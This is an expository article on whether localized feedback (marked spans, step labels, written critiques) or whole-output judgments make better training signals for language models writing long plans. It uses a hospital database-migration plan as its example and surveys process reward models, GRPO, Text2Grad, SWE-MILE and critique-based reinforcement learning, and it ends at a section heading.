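# Localized critiques versus whole-output judgments as training signal for long, complex plans

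## What kinds of feedback there are and how each trains a model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, learn part of their behaviour from feedback. People or other AI systems judge what a model has written, and training then adjusts the model to write more of what they approved. One verdict on the whole usually seems enough for a short answer, but a reviewer of a long plan can choose between localized feedback and a whole-output judgment. Localized feedback concerns a specific part of the output, such as a passage, a step or a line of code. A whole-output judgment is one verdict on the entire output, given as a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two outputs. Researchers disagree about which is the better training signal when a plan has many interdependent steps.

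Suppose a hospital asks a model for a plan to move its booking system to a new database, and the model writes ten steps:

1. List every program that reads or writes bookings, and set a date for the switch.
2. To save disk space, configure the databases to delete their change logs after 7 days.
3. Set up the new database on its own servers.
4. Back up the old database (the plan gives the exact command).
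5. Copy all bookings into the new database.
6. Compare a sample of records in the two databases.
7. Train the front-desk staff.
8. Switch every clinic to the new database over one weekend.
9. If a serious fault appears within 30 days of the switch, roll back: return to the old database and replay all change logs since the switch, so that no booking disappears.
10. After 30 days without a serious fault, shut the old database down.

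The command in step 4 is wrong because it saves the layout of the tables but none of the bookings in them. Anyone who knows the command can see this without reading another step, so the flaw is local. The plan also has an interaction flaw, which arises only from how two or more parts combine. A change log is a running record of every booking made, moved or cancelled. Step 9 needs up to 30 days of these logs, but step 2 deletes them after 7. If the fault appears on day 20, the logs for the first 13 days are gone. Neither step looks wrong by itself, and the hospital could fix the flaw by changing either one, keeping the logs for 30 days or promising a rollback for only 7.

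### From a verdict to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and picks each token according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable.

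*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers sample outputs from a model that can already follow instructions and ask reviewers which ones are better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a task and an output and returns a score. The original model then writes many new outputs. The reward model scores them in place of the reviewers, who could not read them all, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the original model. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

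A comparison is not yet a score. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives plans A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a reviewer prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P for the plan that won. If the reward model scores the winner two points higher, this loss is 0.13, and if it scores the winner two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is larger. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and no term refers to any part of either plan. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, similarly criticizes the reward model for reducing preferences,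 which have many dimensions, to one number.

Because the reward model only approximates real quality, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model being trained drifts from its starting point. This guards against over-optimization, where further training keeps raising the reward model's score but real quality falls. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output without a separate reward model. Where an automatic check exists, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a test for a program, developers can use the outcome of that check as the reward. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result.

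A single reward for a long output does not show which parts caused the result. Working that out is called credit assignment, and one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does very little of it. GRPO samples several outputs for the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of four plans pass a check (reward 1) and two fail (reward 0), every token in the passing plans receives +1 and every token in the failing plans receives −1. The sound steps of a failing hospital plan therefore receive the same penalty as the bad backup command. Sound steps also appear in passing plans, so much of this error cancels out, but only over many samples.

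In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) argues that the problem becomes much harder with agents, whose runs can last more than 100 turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens. One wrong action at turn 3 then causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, assigns credit more finely by estimating, token by token, how much better or worse things went than expected (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Zhang adds that researchers still debate how good these estimates are.

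### The forms of feedback

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, sorts feedback by whether reviewers express it as a ranking, a number or words. A preference is a ranking, and reviewers often grade its strength, for instance on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the grade to a win or loss before training the reward model. A score rates a single output, say from 1 to 5, and developers can turn scores into preferences by pairing the best-rated output with a lower-rated one.

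A pass or fail can come from a person or from an automatic check. For the hospital, the automatic check might be a rehearsal of the move on a copy of the data. Developers can use the result directly as a reward, and they can also train an outcome reward model on it. To do this, they copy that label onto every token, and the model learns to estimate from each point in the text whether the output will pass.

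In marked-span feedback, the reviewer highlights a stretch of text and says what is wrong or right with it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used such marks to train a reward model for each kind of error. They gave a weighted reward at the end of each sentence or part of a sentence, whereas earlier practice had placed a single reward on the last token of the text. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used no reward model in training. Their annotators marked what they liked and disliked in long responses, and a language model rewrote the disliked spans one by one, from left to right. Each version and the next one formed a preference pair, so 277 responses yielded 1,303 pairs, each with one targeted change.

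A step label marks one step as right, wrong or neutral. Developers use step labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step and not only the finished output. A standard process reward model scores a step from the task and the steps before it. In the hospital example, the model's input for scoring step 2 doesn't include step 9, so it can penalize only step 9 for the missing logs, even if the sensible repair is to step 2.

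A written critique explains in ordinary language what is right or wrong with part or all of an output. Some critiques state only that a solution is incorrect, while others evaluate it step by step; *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares the two kinds. Training algorithms work on numbers and probabilities, so a critique has to be converted before a model can train on it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model reads a critique of its first attempt, writes a better second attempt, and then trains to produce the better version on the first try. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher. The model reads the feedback and assigns new probabilities to the next token at each point, and training moves the probabilities it assigns without the feedback towards these new ones.

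Reviewers can also write the correction themselves. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), a study of revisions to structured documents, distinguishes direct edits, which change what the revision request mentions, from cascade edits, which change other parts of the document because of a dependency. If the hospital asked for a 30-day rollback and mentioned only step 9, storing logs for longer in step 2 would be a cascade edit.

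A rubric is a list of criteria that a reviewer scores one by one. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans, a task close to the hospital's. For each of a plan's ten criteria, an AI grader looked at the part of the plan that addressed it and checked that part against seven general guidelines, including consistency with the overall plan. The share of criteria that the plan met became the model's main reward.

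Every form of feedback involves a trade-off. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and free-text critiques as expressive but hard to turn into a number. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep the full critique, through those that use step scores, to those that use a single preference. The table shows what each form of feedback would look like from a reviewer who has noticed both flaws in the hospital plan.

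| Form of feedback | Record of the wrong backup command (step 4) | Record of the log conflict (steps 2 and 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | "The other plan is better" | The same verdict, with no separate trace |
| Score | A lower number | The same number |
| Pass or fail | Fail, if the rehearsal tries to restore the backup | Fail, if the rehearsal includes a rollback more than 7 days after the switch |
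| Marked span | A highlight on the command | A highlight on "7 days", on "30 days" or on both, with no link between them |
| Step label | Step 4: wrong | Usually step 2: right, step 9: wrong |
| Written critique | "This command saves the tables without the bookings" | "Step 9 needs 30 days of logs, but step 2 deletes them after 7" |
| Rubric | Fail on "the backup contains every booking" | Fail on "rollback works for the full 30 days", if the rubric has such a criterion |

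A highlight or a step label is nearly as good as a sentence for the backup command, but not for the logs, because the fault there is in how two steps relate, and marking one of them doesn't show that relation.

### Three meanings of "localized"

"Localized" can describe how much of the plan the reviewer reads, how much of it the verdict refers to, or which tokens the training update changes. Feedback can be localized in one of these senses but not in others.

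A reviewer can read a whole output and mark only one line. CH-Wang and colleagues had their annotators read a source document and two complete responses before highlighting anything. In other setups, a reviewer can judge a part without reading the rest. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) breaks a long text into chunks, which a model summarizes in order with the earlier summaries as context, and a reviewer could check one such summary against its chunk without opening the rest of the book. A reviewer who has read all ten steps of the hospital plan can find the log conflict and still mark only step 2, but one who receives only step 2 has no way to find it. Some objections to localized feedback are therefore objections to partial reading, and do not apply to a reviewer who reads the whole plan first.

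The amount of text each judgment covers can also vary within one feedback scheme. Wu and colleagues judged irrelevance for parts of sentences, factual errors for whole sentences, and missing information for the whole output, since an omission has no passage to highlight.

Training can update a model on selected parts of its output even when the feedback is a single verdict on the whole. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewarded mathematical solutions only for a correct final answer, but restricted the update to the 20% of tokens at which the model was least certain what to write next. On a model with 8 billion parameters, this worked about as well as updating on every token. On one with 32 billion, it scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on the other 80% of tokens made results markedly worse. *Self-Distillation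 Zero* (2026) also starts from a pass or fail verdict and converts it into a reward for each token, with the largest values on the few tokens most relevant to the mistake. Goel and colleagues did the opposite. Their grader reached ten verdicts on parts of a plan, but the training procedure, GRPO, used one total for the whole plan. Even an update aimed at a few tokens changes weights that the model uses for everything it writes.

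### Where the positions part

Advocates of marking the faulty passage or step hold that a reviewer who knows where the error is should record its location. Advocates of written critiques want the reason as well as the location, and a critique can name two steps and the conflict between them. Those who would judge only the whole output argue that a plan succeeds or fails as a whole, and that a misplaced mark teaches the wrong lesson. A fourth position combines local marks with a judgment of the whole. Which position is right depends on how much a model learns from a label on a part compared with a label on the whole, how much feedback an hour of review yields according to measured review times, and how a model changes when it is trained heavily on each signal. It also depends on how many of the flaws in real plans lie between steps, and whether people or AI critics can locate those flaws.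 Few experiments test plans directly, so much of the evidence comes from mathematics, code, translation and long-form text, where the parts may depend on one another less, or in different ways, than the steps of a hospital's migration do.

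## The case for marking the faulty passage or step

### What one score leaves out

Advocates of localized feedback object that a single score discards what the reviewer knows about where the fault is. If a reviewer spots the bad backup command in step 4 of the hospital plan but records only a low score, the faulty step has to be inferred during training by comparing many plans. Marking step 4 removes the need for that comparison.

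*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) argues that whole-output judgments lose the most information on hard tasks. Most of a model's attempts at these tasks contain an error somewhere, so another verdict of "wrong" adds very little information. A label that marks the first error also shows how many steps before it were right. The same is probably true of long plans. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a flaw, only 8% of 50-step plans would be flawless, and a reviewer who rejected every plan without reading it would be right 92% of the time.

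Longer outputs also make training noisier. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the update from one output is its reward multiplied by a sum with one term per token. *BoostAPR* (2026), a study of automatic bug repair, derives that the variance of this update grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Doubling a patch's length therefore doubles the variance, even though usually only a small fraction of the text changes the program's behaviour.

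### A reward for every sentence

Wu and colleagues tested the argument on ordinary prose in 2023, with models that are small by today's standards. One formula combined their reward models for irrelevance, factual error and missing information into a reward for each token t:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

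K is the number of error types, here three. For type k, the output y divides into L_k segments, and segment j ends at token T_j^k. 𝟙 equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so there is a reward only where a segment ends. R_k(x, y, j) is reward model k's score for segment j, and w_k is the weight of that error type. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It compares the probability of token a_t, given the preceding text s_t, under the model in training and under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

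The reward model for each segment takes the whole output y as input, including the text after the segment. A reward model of this design could in principle use step 9 of the hospital plan when scoring step 2, which a standard process reward model cannot do.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the formula with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's answer begins by falsely stating that it takes longer, and that sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The next sentence correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there, and gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality. The answer as a whole gets +0.3 for completeness. In the same example, a conventional reward model gives the entire answer a single score of −0.35, which penalizes the true sentence along with the false one.

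Their simplest experiment trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. They gave it prompts that tend to draw offensive text out of language models, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of its output from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity with it included. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differed almost entirely in where the reward arrived. Before training, the worst of four samples per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.192. The single reward reduced this to 0.130. The sentence rewards reduced it to 0.081, took fewer training steps and produced more fluent text.

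This experiment is hard to fault as a test of location alone, but its setting is very different from long, complex planning. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, the classifier that supplied the rewards also graded the results, and an insult is one of the most localized flaws a text can have.

The question-answering experiment used real annotators and longer answers. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, another small model, with either their three reward models or a single one based on preferences between whole answers. Human graders found fewer irrelevant passages and factual errors after training on the marked errors. Answers were also more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Training on preferences also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers more irrelevant and repetitive than before.

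The advantage shrank when graders judged overall quality. On 200 test questions, they preferred the answers from the model trained on marked errors 61 times (30.5%) and those from the model trained on preferences 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Part of the gain seems to come from asking reviewers a narrower question, whether or not they also mark where the fault is. The reward model for overall preference agreed with annotators on only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model for missing information also compared whole answers, but it agreed with annotators on 70.9% of pairs.

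Wu and colleagues also found that their reward models work against each other. Without the relevance model, answers grew from about 102 tokens to 179 on average, as the language model copied long stretches of its source passages, and the completeness score nearly tripled. Without the factuality model, answers became short and direct but contained more invented facts. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, with the others fixed, cut the average length from 110 tokens to 75. Whoever chooses these weights is in effect judging what a good answer looks like as a whole.

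### Step labels in mathematics

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied mathematics, where steps are easier to separate. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult school-competition problems, with one step on each line. Labellers were given the correct final answer but no reference solution. They marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

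For nearly all of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first wrong step. One reason was to allow a fair comparison with outcome supervision, which labels a solution only by its final result. Both methods give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the position of the first mistake. The other reason was to limit labelling effort, since a person without an answer key must find the first mistake anyway to say that a solution is wrong.

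Stopping early makes sense in a derivation, where later lines usually build on the mistake. It would work badly for the hospital, because a reviewer who stopped at the backup command in step 4 would never reach step 9, where the log conflict becomes apparent.

After training on these labels, the process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Multiplying also penalizes longer solutions, because 40 steps at 0.98 give only 0.45. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty, and it worked nearly as well in their tests.

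The comparison of the two kinds of supervision used best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and an automatic check grades the answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat an outcome reward model at every N, and the gap widened as N grew. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

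The two reward models had learned from quite different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. One group learned from the large model's step labels, up to the first error. A second learned only whether the large model had found any error, and a third learned only whether the final answer was correct. The models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. Those trained on the large model's whole-solution judgments performed better than those trained on the answer check, because some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

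The step labels differed from the stand-in's whole-solution verdicts only in showing where the error was, so this comparison is the strongest single piece of evidence for the argument. However, the study never trained the model that wrote the solutions, so it shows that step labels produce a better judge but not whether they produce a better writer. The small judges also learned from a large judge that had itself been trained on step labels, which may have favoured the method. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar final performance on easier school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to scale, because their own curves show that a small amount of step labelling performs about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling.

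Lightman and colleagues also found that it matters which solutions people label. A random solution often contains an obvious blunder that the reward model already detects, so they preferred convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in the wrong result. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In the small-scale tests, labelling a mix with 80% convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling at random. However, this method requires an answer key. A hospital would need a reliable way to tell that a plausible plan fails before it could pick out the plans most worth marking step by step.

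### Critiques turned into marks

More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, tried to get such marks from ordinary written criticism. They had GPT-4o reason about an output, write a critique of it, and then quote the good and poor phrases identified in the critique. They then trained a smaller model to do the same and used it as the reward model. During reinforcement learning, it writes a critique of each new output and lists the good and poor phrases. Each token in a good phrase receives +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and the rest 0. PPO then updates the model being trained with these token rewards instead of a single score for the whole output.

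In one Text2Grad example, a program had to check whether two strings of brackets could balance when joined in either order. After several updates on a single negative score, the model's code still did not check both orders. The Text2Grad reward model produced a critique that quoted the faulty loop and identified the missing check. After the model was trained on that signal, its function passed the tests.

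The table shows their main results with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary. The code column gives the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks, and AlpacaEval is the win rate on open-ended requests, as judged by an AI.

| Training signal | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (% solved) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
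| One score per output | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Step labels | 0.254 | 60.3 | not tested |
| Marked phrases, without reasoning or critique first | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Marked phrases based on a reasoned critique | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

The full method came first on all three tasks, but the middle rows suggest that locating the fault is not enough. Step labels did worse than a single score on both tasks where Wang and colleagues tried them, and marked phrases without a reasoned critique did worse than the single score on code and on open-ended requests. A mark seems to help when it is accurate, and having to explain the fault first makes it more accurate.

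Marking more of the text did not help either. When GPT-4o labelled individual tokens, it labelled about 70% of them, compared with about 30% for the better method. Many of GPT-4o's labels were on function words with no bearing on quality, and the summaries scored only 0.196.

Part of the gain may come from the critic, because the two methods differed in more than where they applied the reward. The single-score reward model for summaries learned from existing preference data, while Text2Grad learned from GPT-4o's feedback. However, training with marks derived from human feedback scored 0.286 on summaries, close to the full method and well above 0.262.

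How widely the approach applies depends on whether a model can learn to place the marks. On code, the trained reward model found 71% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as faulty, and 84% of its marks were correct. On open-ended requests, it found 22%, and only 46% of its marks were correct. A written plan has no tests to run and can take many acceptable forms, so it is probably more like an open-ended request than code.

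### Code and software agents

Researchers have had to adapt process reward models for code. A mathematical solution divides into lines of reasoning, but *FunPRM* (2026) points out that code has no obvious steps, and that treating each line as a step can produce hundreds. It has the model write its program as a set of functions and scores each function. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a process reward model for writing tests that expose bugs. On step labels that people had verified, the reward model was right 77% of the time.

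Software agents work in conditions closer to those of a long plan. An agent fixing a bug searches a large codebase, reads and edits files, and runs tests, often for 100 turns or more, and the usual reward is based on whether the final program passes. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that a failed attempt may still have found the right file and fixed half the problem, while a successful one may include useless searches and edits that temporarily broke something.

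Their method takes step verdicts from the tests themselves, with no human labels and no reward model. Whenever the agent changes the code, a copy of the project repeats the change and runs the test suite. Progress at that point is

$$\Phi = p - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}(b > 0) - 0.5\,b$$

where p is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, and b is the share of the originally passing tests that now fail. The fixed deduction of 0.1 ensures that even one broken test registers in a suite of thousands. Each action earns the change in Φ that it causes, multiplied by 0.2. An edit that fixes two of four failing tests and breaks one of 100 others moves Φ from 0 to 0.395 and earns 0.079. If the next edit repairs the broken test, it earns 0.021, so the agent gains nothing by breaking things in order to fix them. Earlier actions receive a fraction of later gains, because a good edit often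 depends on an earlier search. The agent also earns a little for opening files that are relevant to the repair. All of this comes on top of the reward for the final result.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the untrained agent solved 53.6%. Training with GRPO on the final result alone raised this to 58.2%, and SWE-MILE raised it to 63.8%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the figures were 30.8%, 33.9% and 39.3%. Some of SWE-MILE's gain over GRPO comes from other changes to the algorithm. With only the progress rewards removed, SWE-MILE scored 59.4% on Verified and 34.7% on Pro, so those rewards added between four and five points. The SWE-MILE agent also needed fewer turns on Verified, about 82 per issue compared with 114 for GRPO.

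Cui and colleagues also tested GiGPO, another kind of step credit, which compares what happened after different attempts reached the same state. It did less well, scoring 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as training on the final result. This may be because two attempts at a software repair rarely pass through the same state. Giving SWE-MILE's own step rewards more weight helped at first and then hurt, especially for the rewards based on tests.

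*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which did fairly well in the same comparison with 60.5%, does not reward individual steps in training. It calls its scorer a process reward model and uses it to choose between possible next actions when the agent is running. In training, however, the scorer reads the finished run and gives it a single score against a rubric written for that issue, with criteria such as which functions the agent should change and whether it tested in a sensible order. Every run that passes the tests outranks every run that fails, and the rubric score only orders runs within each group. In the paper's own experiments, replacing a reward from tests alone with this one raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 61.1% to 63.5% and a 4-billion-parameter model from 36.2% to 38.9%. Feedback about the process can evidently help without being localized, and a paper that uses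 the term "process reward" may not have rewarded individual steps.

SWE-MILE makes a good case for rewarding steps, but its marks come from repeating a whole-output check, running the whole program at every stage. Unlike a half-finished program, which can be tested, a half-written plan usually has nothing to run, so a reviewer has to judge each step by reading it. Even for code generation, where tests exist, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises using step rewards only as a supplement to the final tests.

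### When a step can have a verdict of its own

All of this assumes that the output divides into steps and that a step can be right or wrong by itself, which depends on the task. Wang and colleagues left step labels out of their experiment on open-ended requests because the answers, which averaged about 276 tokens, had no clear intermediate steps to check. Plans usually have numbered steps, which helps, but the model determines how they are divided. The hospital's plan could have combined the backup and the copying in one step, and a label of "wrong" would then have covered sound instructions too.

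The verdict on a step must also hold regardless of what comes later. A line of algebra that divides by zero is invalid whatever follows it. But step 2 of the hospital plan, which deletes the logs after 7 days, is acceptable until step 9 includes a promise that rollback will be possible for 30 days, so the verdict on step 2 depends on text the model had not yet written.

One response is to call a step right if it is likely to lead to a correct answer. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, distinguish this likelihood from whether the reasoning so far is correct. They estimate the likelihood by letting a model continue from the step several times and counting the successes. In their tests, a model that scored correctness caught errors better early in a solution, and one that scored future success did better later. Combining the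 two raised best-of-N accuracy, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, from 66.3% with an ordinary process reward model to 68.3% for one base model, and from 51.5% to 54.1% for another.

Under the forward-looking meaning, step 2 would lose some credit if the model often went on to promise long rollbacks. But that credit depends on the model's habits as much as on the step. A model that always promised a 7-day rollback would get full credit for the same step.

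Competent reviewers must also be able to agree, and they do so reasonably well when judging agents. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step of runs by agents that use tools such as web search. They gave the same label 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Labels were more ambiguous and less consistent on open-ended tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares automatic graders with people and finds that, in all three settings it examines, they agree less on how well an agent worked than on whether it succeeded. It attributes the gap to judging a process being more subjective.

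Finally, the verdicts on the steps have to add up to a verdict on the whole. In a proof they very nearly do, which is why multiplying step scores works. They don't for agents that operate a computer. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) marked bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, and the paper treats the success of a run and the correctness of its steps as separate questions. It also reports that redundant actions are less harmful than incorrect ones but much harder to identify reliably. A plan can also fail when every step in it is correct, because a necessary step is missing. If the hospital's plan had left out step 6, the comparison of records in the two databases, a reviewer could approve each of the nine remaining steps and the clinics could still open on Monday with thousands of bookings missing.

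## The case for written critiques

### What a sentence can carry

In a written critique, a reviewer can explain what is wrong, where, why and how to repair it, and advocates value this freedom. When the hospital plan lacks step 6, the reviewer has no passage to highlight but can still write "Check the copied bookings before the switch." For the log conflict, the reviewer can name both steps and add that changing either one would help.

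Critiques also require less from the reviewer than corrections do. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* that overseers can improve a model merely by evaluating its outputs, without writing better ones. A database administrator can explain the log conflict in one sentence but might need hours to rewrite the whole plan.

Written critiques should help most when every sampled plan fails, because the plans then all get the same reward and GRPO has no difference to learn from. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested critiques in this situation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on outcome rewards until it stopped improving. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model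 found a valid revision for 7% of those questions, and adding the correct final answer did not help. With a step-by-step critique, it found a valid revision for 55%.

The model had the critique as input when it wrote those revisions. The hospital wants a sound plan on the first request, so training has to extend the improvement to plans the model writes without a critique.

### Imitating the revised output

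The oldest method trains a model on corrected versions of its own outputs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had a language model summarize a text, then wrote feedback on how to improve the summary. The model used its draft and the feedback to produce several revisions. They used a scoring function to pick the revision that best matched the feedback, then fine-tuned the model to write such summaries from the text alone.

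Evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained using only 100 pieces of feedback to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 points. When a model was fine-tuned on its own unrevised drafts instead, its summaries were preferred 44% of the time. However, the researchers both wrote the feedback and judged the final summaries.

In the larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), many annotators wrote the feedback. Revisions that used it won 63.9% of their comparisons, but revisions written without feedback won 59.4%, so much of the improvement came from trying again. Picking the best of five revisions raised the 63.9% to 69.1%, while human summaries won 83.2%.

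Imitation also uses only revisions that succeed. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct revisions guided by critiques, the model averaged 35.2% across eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 41.2% when trained using GRPO with an outcome reward and no critiques. More recent methods therefore use critiques within reinforcement learning.

### Getting it right at the first try

The obvious way to train a model with written critiques is to let it answer, show it a critique, let it answer again, and reward both answers. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues found that this mostly teaches the model to use critiques. Its second answers improve, but its first answers are often no better than after ordinary training.

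Their first remedy trains the model to give the second answer straight away. Suppose the model writes a hospital plan, reads the critique about the logs, and writes a new plan that keeps them for 30 days. If the new plan earns a good reward, training makes it more probable in response to the hospital's original request, with no critique in view. The strength of the update is

$$A_i = R(x, y_i^{\text{second}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j^{\text{first}})$$

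where x is the request, R is the reward, and N is the number of first attempts. It matters that the average comes from the first attempts. If one of four first plans passes and all four revisions pass, each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average of the revisions would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from critiques that worked every time.

The other remedy trains the model to predict the reviewer's critique from the request and its own plan, alongside the usual training on rewards. This requires no successful revision. Song and colleagues argue that when few attempts succeed, the model learns very little about the task from rewards alone but learns something from every critique. A model trained this way can also criticize and revise its own drafts later.

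They tested both remedies on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, wrote the critiques. The table shows the quality of first answers after training.

| Task | GRPO without critiques | Giving the revised answer at the first try | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle (% correct) | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics (% correct) | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
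| LitBench, short stories (score out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, varied writing (score out of 10) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on the puzzle and modest in mathematics. Because the critic is so large, some of the gain may come from its knowledge passing to the smaller model. But the content of the critiques also mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the first method did worse on both the puzzle and MATH500.

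### Mixing revisions into reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues' Critique-GRPO adds revisions to the group of outputs that GRPO learns from. The model first samples several solutions to a problem. If none is correct, it reads a critique of each and writes a revision, and each revision gets its own reward. The method then adds a few revisions, preferably correct ones, to the original solutions and trains the model on the mixed group. One correct revision among failures makes the rewards differ, so the group provides a training signal again. The method also gives extra weight to words in the revisions that the model would rarely have written by itself.

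On the eight reasoning benchmarks, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 41.2% with GRPO to 47.1%. Critiques account for only part of the increase. The same method reached 44.6% with "the generated solution is incorrect" in place of each critique, so the explanations added about 2.5 points. They added about 2.2 points on the larger Qwen3-8B. Much of the remaining gain came from the extra weight on unfamiliar words.

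Those benchmarks have correct answers, which plans usually lack. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Critique-GRPO on open-ended conversation and writing. The reward came from a model that compared each response with a reference response. On Qwen3-8B, the average score was 66.96 with critiques and 66.97 without them. The paper's own method, GOLF, scored 69.26. It shows the model several failed attempts together with all their critiques, and trains it to revise as well as to answer. On these tasks, a critique of a single attempt added almost nothing. The gain came mainly from combining critiques of different failures, and partly from the extra training in revision.

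### From a critique to token-level updates

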